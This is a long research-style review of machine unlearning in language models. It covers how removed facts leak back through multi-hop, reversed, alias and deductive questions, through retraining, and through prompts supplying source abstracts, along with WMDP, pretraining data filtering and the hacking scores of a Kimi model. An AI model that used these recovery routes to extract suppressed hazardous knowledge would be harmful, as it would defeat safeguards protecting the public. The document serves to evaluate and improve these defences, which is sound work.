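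The researcher also read samples of the explanations the two RMU versions gave when their answers changed after the internal pattern was cancelled. Only 40–47% supported the right answer, and the rest contradicted it or had little to do with it. Multiple-choice scores can therefore exaggerate how much usable knowledge has returned.

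## How much removed knowledge comes back through indirect questions

Deeb and Roger recovered most of the removed knowledge by training the model again, which people who use a chatbot through a website can't do. But anyone who can talk to the model can ask an indirect question, so if such questions work, they make the content available to all of those people. Researchers who ask the same unlearned models direct and indirect questions often find that the indirect ones recover more of the removed knowledge. The results vary with the method, the model and the form of the question, though, and some of the correct answers can be explained without a hidden route to the removed fact.

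### Leakage and the number of hops

The Jack Torrance question comes from a method that builds questions from the model's own knowledge. Before any unlearning, Shah and colleagues ask the model about a person such as Stephen King and convert its answers into triples. They then ask about the items in those answers and repeat the process, adding fewer new items each time. For a typical celebrity, the graph has about 58 items after the first round of expansion, 104 after the second and 141 after the third. Each question is made from a path through the graph that ends at King. One three-hop question describes Torrance as the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel instead of naming him.

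They tried 12 unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table gives the percentage of questions the model still answered correctly for five of these methods. The last column covers facts that the model should have kept and that are one step away from the removed ones, such as who the protagonist of *The Shining* is.

| Method | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Neighbouring facts kept |
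|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 | 98.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 44.6 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 | 47.1 |
| NPO, held close to the original model on retained text | 17.8 | 22.3 | 31.4 | 69.6 |
| Logit difference | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 | 74.2 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 | 77.2 |
| Average of all 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 61.7 |

(The logit-difference method subtracts the scores of an assistant model trained on the unwanted material. Task vectors subtract the weight changes that such training causes.)

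Leakage rose with each added hop for all 12 methods. The rise is steeper when each score is taken as a share of the score before unlearning, because the original model did worse on three-hop questions than on the others. By that measure, about 20% of the answers survived on one-hop questions, 28% on two-hop and 40% on three-hop. Shah and colleagues found nearly the same averages for questions about invented authors, and similar ones in two other small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and IBM's Granite 3.2.

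The result is surprising because most of these questions require a chain of facts ending in the removed one, and a model that needs every fact should answer no more often than it recalls the least-retained one. Suppose the first fact survives unlearning as often as the average neighbouring fact (62%) and the second as often as the average direct answer (20%). If the two were independent, a model that needed both would answer about 12% of two-hop questions. The models actually answered 27%, so they must have had some way of answering that the direct question didn't use.

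Replacing the intermediate item in the two-hop questions with another name for it raised average leakage by 2.4 points, to 29.4%. Prompting the models to work step by step left leakage close to its original level, at 26.9%. This is surprising, because a model that writes out its steps should encounter the suppressed question.

An independent comparison agrees that models usually forget chains less thoroughly. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, took facts from Wikidata, trained Llama 3 8B to forget them using only direct questions, and then asked about them in other ways. They used only questions that the original model could answer. After NPO, the model failed on these proportions of the questions:

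| Question | Share the model no longer answered |
|---|---|
| Direct | 63.5% |
| Reworded | 59.5% |
| Two or three hops | 40.6% |
| Reversed | 20.9% |

Of the seven existing methods Dahal and colleagues tested this way, six removed fewer answers to multi-hop questions than to direct ones. The exception was gradient difference, which removed very few of either. When the researchers trained the models on fill-in-the-blank statements instead of questions, a method that edits facts in place was also an exception.

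Reversed questions recovered the most removed knowledge. They give the object of the triple and ask for the subject. For example, if the removed fact is a country's capital, the reversed question names the city and asks which country it is the capital of. This result fits the evidence that models store the two directions of a fact as separate links. A developer who wants to hide the fact would have to remove both links.

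### How firm the hop result is

The averages in Shah and colleagues' table look more precise than they are. Each comes from three runs, and each run removed 1% of a benchmark's 200 celebrities, so the results for real people are based on at most six people. The researchers sampled 100 questions of each kind, so for a single method, a 7-point difference between two samples is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 6 points. All 12 methods show a difference in the same direction, but they share the same celebrities and questions, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 12 independent confirmations.

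The direct and indirect questions also don't come in matched pairs. One of the paper's three-hop examples asks who is married to the author of the book about Jack Torrance (Tabitha King). That chain passes through the removed link and continues to a different answer. If many three-hop questions were like this, part of the rise in leakage could be due to which facts the questions asked for rather than the number of hops.

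Matching direct and indirect questions by fact would also let developers count the facts that fail the direct test but still come back indirectly, which is what they most need to know. That number can't be calculated from the averages alone. Even if every fact had one direct and one two-hop question, with averages of 20.1% and 27.0%, the share of facts that only the indirect question exposes could be anywhere from 7% to 27%. It would be 7% if every fact that the model still gave directly also came back indirectly, and 27% if none did.

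Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning disrupts the route that direct questions take through the model but leaves open the one that indirect questions take. They used Patchscopes to read the model's representations for one pair of questions. When the question named *The Shining*, "Stephen King" became readable in the middle layers. When it named Jack Torrance, the novel became readable somewhere in layers 1 to 11 and King somewhere in layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, the model almost never resolved the direct question, but it still processed the indirect one in the same two stages.

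This is plausible because researchers saw something similar when they edited Spain's capital and later layers still produced the old answer. But they chose the example because the direct question failed and the indirect one worked, and they leave a quantitative analysis to others. Layers 12 to 32 also include most of the middle of the model, so the two routes aren't clearly separate. Stronger evidence would come from disabling the supposed later route in many such cases and checking whether the indirect answers disappeared.

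### Six forms of indirect question

If extra hops always made removed facts easier to reach, other researchers should find the same thing with other questions. Qian and colleagues (August 2026) didn't. They tested six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which gives 18 combinations of method and model. For each combination they measured

$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}.$$

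A score of 100% means the model lost every answer, and a negative score means it did better after unlearning. The table shows the average score over the 18 combinations, and a lower average means more leakage.

| Form of question | Average forget quality | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared feature of two things | 53.0% | 10.8% | 87.9% |
| Alias | 47.3% | 18.0% | 82.3% |
| Direct | 44.4% | 5.8% | 80.4% |
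| Chain | 42.7% | −16.3% | 82.8% |
| Elimination of alternatives | 38.6% | 4.7% | 81.3% |
| General rule applied to a case | 35.5% | −54.8% | 76.7% |
| Backward reasoning from a negative | 33.6% | −43.9% | 88.6% |

On average, chains brought back barely more removed knowledge than direct questions did. In 8 of the 18 combinations, the models lost a larger share of their answers to chains than to direct questions. Gradient ascent on Llama, for example, removed 72.0% of direct answers and 82.8% of answers to chains. Aliases brought back slightly less knowledge than direct questions, but slightly more in Shah and colleagues' experiment. The differences between methods and models are much larger than the average differences between forms of question.

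Qian and colleagues emphasize that a developer who tests only direct questions and chains can miss leaks. In their tests, Llama lost 63.5% of its answers to chains after unlearning with task vectors, but only 27.6% of its answers to backward questions. The type of question that leaks most also depends on the unlearning method. Elimination questions tended to leak most after gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, whereas backward and rule questions often leaked more after two methods that target particular words or the model's attention to them.

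How to interpret these leaks depends on what the questions use. An alias question is a rewording. A chain in this test can begin with the removed link. For example, one question asks which continent Louis Joseph's country is in, so the answer is Europe rather than the removed fact (his country). A shared-feature question asks, for instance, what Hedwig and Pigwidgeon from the Harry Potter books have in common (both are owls). If a developer had removed only the fact that Hedwig is an owl, the model might still reach the answer through Pigwidgeon. If the developer had removed both facts, the question would just be a rewording with two cues.

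Some examples of the other three forms, which look like deductions, contain part of the answer. One asks what Harry Potter is responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker. Even if Harry's position has been removed from the model, it can still answer that Seekers catch the Snitch, because the question states that he is one. A backward question states that all students of Dumbledore learn advanced magic and that a certain person won't, then asks what follows. Someone who has never heard of Hogwarts could conclude that this person isn't a student of Dumbledore. A right answer to such a question shows that the model can still reason, but is little evidence that it retains a removed fact.

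This may help explain the strangest results. After unlearning with the attention-based method, Llama's accuracy rose by 44% on backward questions and by 55% on rule questions, relative to its accuracy before unlearning. Unlearning probably changed how the model answers in a way that happened to suit these questions, since it can't have added the missing facts.

The original models also answered only 61–66% of the multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 82–85% of the direct ones, which limits how far we can compare the two forms. For example, if guessing alone gets 20% of one form's questions right and the original model scored 66% on them, even complete erasure would produce a forget quality of only 70%.

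A proper test of deduction has to find out which supporting facts the model kept. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* extracts related facts from the unlearned model and uses a second language model to judge what they still imply. It concludes that ordinary tests often greatly overestimate how well unlearning works. This approach comes closest to a user asking several innocent questions and combining the answers, because the unlearned model doesn't have to make the deduction itself. However, the judge may have learned the removed fact in its own training, so the result depends on how well its instructions restrict it to the extracted facts.

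### What more thorough forgetting costs

A method can stop a model from leaking removed knowledge by making the model much less useful. One method in Dahal and colleagues' comparison only instructed the model, in its prompt, to behave as if it had forgotten. The model then failed on every direct question and 95% of the multi-hop ones. But it refused to answer 71.5% of the time, and its score on facts it should have kept fell from 72.8% to 27.3%.

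The damage in Shah and colleagues' experiment was worst near the target. On average, the models kept 61.7% of facts one step away and 67.7% of facts two steps away. Erasing nearby facts also removes the first hops of many chains that indirect questions rely on. A developer could reduce leakage through Jack Torrance by making the model forget who Torrance is, without changing the link from the novel to King.

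Unlearning methods can protect the knowledge a model should keep without leaking much more of what was removed. Gradient ascent alone leaked 24.8% on average across the three question lengths and kept 53.1% of the knowledge it should have. Adding either of two standard safeguards raised retention to about 74% and leakage only to about 27%. The logit-difference method leaked least, at 19.3%, and kept 79.7%. Task vectors kept slightly more than that but leaked more than twice as much. The trade-off between forgetting a fact and keeping related facts therefore varies by method.

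Qian and colleagues are more pessimistic, partly because they require a method to remove the knowledge, resist attempts to bring it back and preserve the model's general reasoning. None of the six methods they tested did well at all three. PALU, which evens out the probabilities of the model's most likely next words at sensitive points, was best at removing knowledge and resisting its recovery on Llama, but the model kept only 49.9% of its score on a set of hard reasoning problems. RMU preserved 99.2% of that score but removed little knowledge. The researchers could often restore removed answers without teaching the models anything new, and somewhat more often for multi-hop questions than for direct ones.

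The size of the trade-off is uncertain. Qian and colleagues report a forget quality of 93.0% for PALU on Llama, which is hard to reconcile with their results for each form of question, where PALU scored 21.0% on direct questions and at most 80.6% on any form. They also didn't test the logit-difference method. Shah and colleagues did, but they measured retained facts and not general reasoning, so the method might have drawbacks that their test couldn't detect.

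### Predicting leakage from connectedness

Unlike the work above, an experiment from October 2025 used the theory of spreading activation to predict which facts would leak. The researchers built a graph of 1,296 people, places and things from the Harry Potter books, linked according to how often they appear together. They calculated nine measures of how well connected the items in a prompt are, and reported a correlation of 0.77 between connectedness and how much factual material unlearned models produced.

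If the result held up, a developer could identify the facts most likely to leak before removing anything. But the details of the first version don't support it well. In a regression that predicted factual answers, connectedness had a coefficient of −0.793, which would mean that better-connected prompts produced fewer facts. The p-value was 0.065, so there may have been no relationship. The experiment also covered only one fictional world and one unlearning method.

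A revised version is much larger. It adds US senators from 2000 to 2010 as a second subject and gradient ascent as a second method, and uses 28,800 prompts in all, on four models with between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters. It concentrates on one of the nine measures,

$$C = \sum_{n} f_n \, \delta^{d_n}, \qquad \delta = 0.85,$$

where $f_n$ is how often item $n$ appears in the prompt and $d_n$ is its distance in links from the nearest of a few central items. Each link therefore reduces an item's contribution by 15%.

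Before unlearning, the correlation between this score and factual recall was between 0.39 and 0.51. Training the model towards generic text in place of the unwanted material lowered it to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent, combined with a penalty for drifting from the original model, made it negative, between −0.14 and −0.25. The researchers take this to mean that the first method only blocks the output, whereas gradient ascent disrupts the stored associations, especially where they are densest.

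To test whether connectedness causes the difference, the researchers rewrote 100 poorly connected prompts to raise their connectedness scores and 100 well-connected prompts to lower them. The table shows factual recall before and after the rewriting.

| Rewriting | After training on generic text | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly connected prompts, score raised | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
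| Well-connected prompts, score lowered | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

Recall moved in the predicted direction in all four cases, which looks like strong evidence for the theory, but the gradient-ascent results also contradict it. Before rewriting, the well-connected prompts produced more factual recall than the poorly connected ones (37% compared with 13%), when a negative correlation should mean less. After rewriting, prompts with high connectedness scores produced 4% and those with low scores produced 62%. If connectedness were the main influence, prompts with similar scores should give similar results whether they were original or rewritten.

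Rewriting the prompts changed much more than their connectedness. One original prompt says that Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during the battle. The new version gives her full name and also names the spell, two companions, a place and a particular battle. The formula adds up the items in a prompt, so naming more of them raises the score even if they have few connections. A prompt with one central character scores 1, and adding three items that are each one link away raises the score to 3.55. A model that has just read all those names has more material for a factual reply, whether or not any activation spreads.

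The measure of recall makes this worse. Other language models estimated what percentage of each response was factual, and didn't check whether it contained a particular removed fact. A vague prompt about several unnamed students tends to produce a vague answer, which would count as a failure of recall even if nothing had been removed from the model. Certain rewordings of the prompts raised the scores for most of the models but not all, which again could reflect either what knowledge a model retains or how it writes.

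The formula is also an odd translation of the theory. It leaves out ACT-R's limit on total attention and its penalty for fan, and it gives higher scores for closeness to the most central characters, who have the largest fans. The score depends only on the words of the prompt, so it is the same for every model, before and after unlearning. The experiment may have found something useful about which prompts draw factual replies, but it didn't measure activation spreading inside a model. A regression predicted factual replies with 76% accuracy on the subjects used to fit it, but accuracy was 64% when the researchers fitted it to Harry Potter and tested it on the senators, and 59% when they did the reverse.

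### Shortcuts, guesses and incomplete removal

Some of the leakage in these experiments is knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. After Shah and colleagues' 12 methods, the models still gave a fifth of the answers when asked directly. In the Harry Potter and senators experiment, training on generic text lowered the largest model's factual recall about senators only from 55.5% to 50.6%, so an indirect question that succeeds in that model isn't recovering removed knowledge. But incomplete removal can explain why a chain does better than a direct question about the same fact only if the model stores more than one copy of the link and unlearning reached only some of them.

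Shortcuts could explain it, because training a model to forget the answer to "Who wrote *The Shining*?" may not weaken a direct association between Jack Torrance and Stephen King. The scores before unlearning suggest that shortcuts were common. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 97.2% of Shah and colleagues' two-hop questions and 84.1% of their three-hop questions. When much larger models from 2024 had to answer immediately, they failed most of the questions that Yang and colleagues had filtered to exclude shortcuts, except when the bridge was a country. A small model is unlikely to combine facts about novels and their characters so reliably in a single pass, so it probably either had shortcuts for many of the questions or was writing out steps.

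The way Shah and colleagues built the questions makes shortcuts even more likely. Before writing them, they asked the model to rate how relevant each triple was to the celebrity and dropped those with low ratings. This keeps irrelevant facts out of the graph, but it also selects cues that the model already associates closely with the answer. Testing only facts that the model could retrieve beforehand is necessary, but it has a similar effect, because a question is more likely to pass this filter if the model has an easy way to answer it.

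Longer questions may also leak more because they contain more cues. "The book whose protagonist is the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel" mentions a caretaker, winter and a distinctively named hotel, and each could make "Stephen King" a somewhat more likely answer. If recall works by adding up such partial contributions, leakage would rise with the number of relevant words in the question, and the number of hops would not matter in itself. Researchers could test this by adding relevant details to a one-hop question, or by writing three-hop questions with as few distinctive words as possible.

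Guessing distorts results most for chains that begin with the removed link. Suppose a person's country has been removed from a model, and someone asks for the continent. If half the people in the test are European, a model that always answers "Europe" gets half the questions right, and it looks as if it still had the country. Guessing helps much less on the direct question, which has far more possible answers, so comparing the two makes the indirect question look better at recovering knowledge than it is.

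Models can also learn what a test's answers tend to look like. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors and tested it on questions about others. The authors were unrelated, and Phi-1.5 was released before they were invented, but its accuracy on the new authors still rose significantly. The questions must have contained patterns that gave away some of the answers. Without a comparison model, a researcher could easily have mistaken the improvement for the return of removed knowledge.

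We can correct for guessing if we know how well a model does without the fact. Let $b$ be the accuracy before unlearning, $a$ the accuracy afterwards and $c$ the accuracy of a control model that never learned the fact. The share of the knowledge that survived is then roughly

$$L = \frac{a - c}{b - c}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model answers 98% of direct questions before unlearning and 20% afterwards, while the control model answers 5%. Then $L = 15/93$, or 16%. Suppose it also answers 97% of the indirect continent questions before unlearning and 45% afterwards, while the control model answers 40%. Then $L = 5/57$, or 9%. The raw score after unlearning is more than twice as high for the indirect questions as for the direct ones, but after the correction, the indirect questions recover about half as much.

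An unlearned model may also fail a chain without having lost the targeted fact, because the training damaged its ability to combine facts or made it forget the first hop instead. This could explain some of the eight combinations in which Qian and colleagues found that models forgot the answers to chained questions more thoroughly than the answers to direct ones. So we can't conclude from a low rate of leakage through indirect questions that the fact is gone, or from a high rate that the model found another route to it.

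### What a cleaner test would need

Feng and colleagues propose two principles for testing unlearned models. The test should add as little information as possible, and it should reflect the ways in which people will actually use the model, including open-ended writing as well as multiple choice. Applied to indirect questions, and combined with the problems above, they suggest a design along these lines:

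1. *Train two models that differ only in the fact.* One sees that an invented novelist wrote an invented novel, and the other doesn't. Unlearning then applies to the first, and the second supplies the control score $c$. Comparing the two would catch lucky guesses, patterns in the questions and premises that give the answer away.
2. *Ask about the same fact in every form.* Each fact needs a direct question, a rewording, a chain, a detour and a deduction, so that researchers can report how often the indirect questions succeed when the direct one fails.
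3. *Control the shortcuts.* Some of the first cues should appear in the same training documents as the final answer and others should never do so. If only the first group leaks, the models are using shortcuts.
4. *Keep the wording comparable.* Questions with one, two and three hops should contain about the same number of distinctive names and details.
5. *Include facts that the model should keep.* If it also fails chains about other novelists, unlearning has damaged its reasoning or its knowledge of the subject.
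6. *Allow and forbid written steps in separate runs.* Chains and deductions may behave quite differently in the two conditions.

Detours around the removed link and deductions from other facts would then show whether the content is available without that link. For chains that pass through the link, researchers would still have to look for the intermediate answer inside the model and try replacing it.

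The invented novelist would have to appear throughout the original training data, though, in reviews, biographies and conversations about other books, much as Stephen King does in the real data. Balesni and colleagues found that facts taught in a short final round of training can be hard to chain together, and Deeb and Roger found that they can be unusually easy to remove, so testing on such facts would make unlearning look more successful than it is. Including the novelist from the start means training at least two models from the beginning, which is affordable for small models but expensive for models as large as the ones people use.

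## Whether the findings apply to hazardous knowledge

Stephen King is an easy subject for an unlearning experiment because many web pages mention him and most facts about him are short and easy to check. Knowledge that could help someone make a weapon appears mainly in specialist papers and manuals, so a model's training data contains fewer examples of it, in fewer contexts. Such knowledge also often consists of procedures, which may be useless unless every step is right.

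Indirect routes should work less well for rare knowledge. Models recall obscure facts less reliably than famous ones and have had less training in using them in multi-step reasoning, so tests using facts about celebrities may overstate how much specialist knowledge would leak.

### Facts and procedures

A model either names a novel's author correctly or it doesn't, whereas a procedure has steps, each with its own quantities and conditions, and one mistake can ruin the result. If someone who has never baked needs five pieces of information to make sourdough bread and a model supplies four, the model scores 80% on a test of separate facts, but the person may still be unable to make the bread.

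The steps of a procedure serve a common purpose, so someone who understands baking can often work out a missing step in a recipe, whereas understanding novels doesn't reveal who wrote *The Shining*. Procedures are probably harder than single facts to retrieve whole by association, but easier to complete by deduction. The experiments with indirect questions asked for one fact at a time, so we can't tell from their leakage rates how often a model would reveal a whole procedure.

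Their designs are also hard to transfer to dangerous subjects. Shah and colleagues build their questions from what the model says about a person before unlearning. They expect this to work badly for expert knowledge, such as novel proteins or computer security threats, because models often answer inconsistently on such topics. They call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because they have to elicit removed knowledge to show that it survives, and this kind is the hardest to elicit. *The Limits of Obliviate* (Shah and Le, 2025), the first version of the Harry Potter experiment on connectedness, leaves open whether its findings extend to sensitive subjects. Shah and Le suggest that models may encode fiction differently from facts about the real world.

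Deeb and Roger included questions related to hazardous knowledge, but they recovered the answers by retraining the model. This doesn't show that someone could get those answers by asking the model about a related topic.

### What the WMDP questions measure

Deeb and Roger took those questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a widely used test of unlearning in dangerous subjects. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with the unlearning method now known as RMU. They describe 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 in the public set. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The work cost over $200,000, which helps explain why researchers who need several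 forms of question about every fact ask about celebrities instead.

Publishing dangerous knowledge to test for it would spread that knowledge, so Li and colleagues ask about its precursors, its components and closely related topics. They treat the fact that ransomware is a type of malware as general computer security knowledge that a model should keep. Their benchmark covers reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code) but leaves out anything as sensitive as how to attack a power grid.

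The hope is that removing the middle level of knowledge from a model will also remove much of the most dangerous level. This is plausible when the dangerous knowledge builds on the material the questions cover. But if a model learned something dangerous from another source, removing related knowledge might block only some of the paths to it.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They add that a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. So the benchmark tests knowledge of facts but leaves procedures largely untested.

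A low score is weaker evidence of missing knowledge in an unlearned model than in one that never learned the material. Suppressing knowledge also lowers the score, and unrelated training can then restore most of the score, as happened with the version of Llama 3 unlearned with RMU.

Multiple-choice scores also make it hard to tell how much knowledge a model keeps after unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score from 73% to 50%. The model has kept about half of its knowledge if the baseline is random guessing, but about 15% if the baseline is the longest-option rule.

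O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter question sets to address the problem of models guessing from the answer options. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they kept 1,076 questions that make sense without the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer separately, so that it couldn't pick the odd one out by seeing the answers side by side.

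### If a procedure needs five facts

Suppose someone needs five facts, and a developer has tried to remove all of them. After unlearning, the models in Shah and colleagues' experiment still answered 33.9% of three-hop questions. If each fact leaked at that rate, independently of the others, the chance of getting all five would be

$$0.339^5 = 0.00448,$$

or about 0.4%. The result is very sensitive to the rate. With the 28.1% leakage of the logit-difference method it would be 0.2%, and with the 54.1% of task vectors it would be 4.6%. The table keeps the average of 33.9% as the starting point and changes one assumption at a time, using invented numbers.

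| Assumption | Chance of getting everything needed |
|---|---|
| All five facts leak independently | 0.4% |
| Half of all procedures leak each fact at 60%, the other half at 7.8% | 3.9% |
| The five facts leak together or not at all | 33.9% |
| The person already has three of the five | 11.5% |
| The original model could answer only half of the questions | 0.03% |

In the second and third rows, the average fact still leaks 33.9% of the time, but leaks are correlated, so facts from the same procedure tend to either leak together or not leak. This variation between procedures always raises the chance of getting all five facts, because the procedures that leak most account for far more than their share of complete sets.

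There is some reason to expect the recovery of different facts to be correlated. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal representations of unwanted text while preserving the others. The protection soon failed when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text, although that text was unrelated to the biology the method was meant to suppress. This single change to the weights seems to have restored many facts at once. Deeb and Roger similarly found that retraining a model on some facts restored others. Indirect questions do not change the weights, however, so they might recover facts one at a time.

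People can also fill gaps from textbooks, colleagues or another model, as in the fourth row. Someone with that much background is more likely than a novice to notice a wrong answer. The calculation counts only right answers, so it ignores the risk that a novice will not notice a wrong one. At a leakage rate of about a third, roughly two thirds of the model's replies are wrong or missing. The wrong ones aren't marked, so a novice could collect four correct steps and a false one without knowing which to distrust.

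The last row covers how much the model knew before unlearning. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, unlearning left about 40% of the original model's three-hop answers intact. If the original model could answer only half of the questions about a specialist subject, and the same share of those answers survived, the model would still answer about 20% of the questions after unlearning. The real figure might be lower, since specialist answers are harder to guess than "Stephen King" and fewer shortcuts lead to rarer facts.

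These rows differ too widely to support a forecast. Researchers could narrow the range without using hazardous knowledge by removing an obscure but harmless procedure from a model, such as how to tune a harpsichord, and counting how often the model recovers all of the steps together.

### Leaving the material out of training

If a model never learned a fact, neither a chain nor a detour can retrieve it. The model can only guess the fact, deduce it or take it from the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues came close to this situation by training models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove weapons-related biology.

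Their strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two keywords from a list that another language model had extracted from 24,453 specialist documents. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage, which must have included a lot of harmless biology. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and restored many of them, so only 5.0% of that stage was removed. Filtering accounted for less than 1% of the computation, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

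The filtered models did no better than chance on the questions without visible options. They scored higher than the models with circuit breaking when the options were visible, possibly because they had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

The filtered models also resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, whereas several hundred steps or fewer can undo earlier safeguards. Training on Wikipedia text did not change their scores, as one would expect if there was no suppressed knowledge to release. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, but they think an attacker would find it harder to obtain good specialist text than to pay for the computation.

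A broad filter has an advantage over unlearning against indirect routes. Unlearning usually spares the neighbouring facts that indirect questions start from, whereas the keyword filter removed whole documents, and with them many of those facts as well as the hazardous content.

Filtering didn't stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and an abstract together. The researchers point out that someone who already has the right paper may gain little from a model that repeats its contents. The result matters more for procedures, where a person might have most of the steps and want help connecting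 them.

The filtered and unfiltered models could also be the matched pair needed for a clean test of unlearning, since they have the same design and differ mainly in whether their training data covered the subject.

### A hacking test after filtering

Filtering had a much smaller effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot kept general coding but removed security-related material from the training data and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks. The company also trained a version without these cuts and tested both in-house, in a controlled environment, on finding and exploiting flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin,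 2026) reports the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts took away 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new training would otherwise have added, or about a sixth. The effect looks larger in the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The released model was still far better at hacking than K3. K3's low starting score wasn't peculiar to Moonshot's test. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 had scored 32.2% on a different test by the British and American governments, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models.

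Some of the remaining ability may rest on older knowledge. The launch post on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, and Maier (2026) specifies in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the cuts applied to the middle and final stages. K3.1 Pro therefore kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its original training, and the new training may have made it better at using that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the beginning.

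The filter may also have missed material. Security knowledge is scattered through ordinary programming material because developers discuss flaws when they fix them. A filter strict enough to catch all of it would also remove a lot of useful code. Moonshot did not publish enough detail about the training data to estimate how much the filter missed.

Another possible explanation is general skill. Maier notes that the model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. A capable programmer could work out a good deal from that without having studied hacking. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included the abstract.

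General skill probably explains much of the result, but it may not explain all of it. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored only about 5 points higher than K3 (61.2% against 56.0%), while its hacking score was 48 points higher. Scores on different tests needn't rise together, so this is weak evidence that some security material remained after filtering. A better check would be to train several versions with increasingly strict filters. If the hacking score kept falling while coding ability stayed the same, incomplete filtering would be the likelier cause. If the hacking score levelled off, the model would probably be inferring what it needed or using knowledge carried over from K3.

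O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies that don't require it, such as producing toxic text. Hacking seems to fall in between, since it uses some specialist facts and a great deal of ordinary programming. Filtering should therefore work better against hazards that depend on facts nobody could work out than against those a competent generalist could reconstruct. How much a model can reconstruct depends on how well it reasons. O'Brien and colleagues used small models and stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions. A model as capable as K3.1 Pro might deduce some answers that theirs could not, even if it had never read them.

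## Methods that try to close the indirect routes

A developer who wants to make a fact unreachable has to cut every route to it, and each cut removes something that people may want the model to know. The methods below mostly try to break only the connection between two particular items, such as *The Shining* and Stephen King. By design, they leave other routes to King open, such as the question about Tabitha King's husband.

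### The smallest set of facts to remove

Suppose a developer wants to remove from a model the fact that Anna is Carl's grandmother. The model has four other facts: Anna is Ben's mother, Ben is Carl's father, Anna is Dora's mother, and Dora is Ben's full sister. The table shows what happens when the developer removes some of these along with the target.

| Also removed | Can the target still be deduced? | What the model loses |
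|---|---|---|
| Anna is Ben's mother | Yes | Nothing for long, because the fact follows from the two about Dora |
| Ben is Carl's father | No | Who Carl's father is |
| Anna is Ben's mother, and Anna is Dora's mother | No | Who Anna's children are |
| Anna is Ben's mother, and Dora is Ben's full sister | No | Who Ben's mother and sister are |

If all facts are equally valuable, the second option loses the least, because both routes from Anna to Carl depend on the fact that Ben is Carl's father. A developer who wants to keep that fact has to give up two others.

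Wu and colleagues, who call this kind of removal deep unlearning, use a search-and-prune algorithm to find such sets. It starts with the target and looks for every combination of facts that would restore it. It removes one fact from each combination, then checks whether other facts would restore the one it removed. If it removes the fact that Anna is Ben's mother, it finds the route through Dora and has to cut that as well. Finally, it puts back any fact that didn't need to be removed. Different choices of which facts to remove lead to different sets, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the smallest.

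To test existing unlearning methods, Wu and colleagues taught four small models about invented families with plausible birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. They scored each attempt on recall, the share of a sufficient set that the method removed, and on accuracy, the share of all other facts that the model kept. Removing a single fact thoroughly could require removing more than ten others.

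None of the four methods removed at least 80% of a sufficient set while keeping at least 80% of the other facts. Gradient ascent did best overall, but when it removed that much, the models kept only 62–77% of the other facts. Facts close to the target were lost most often. The two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without losing many other facts.

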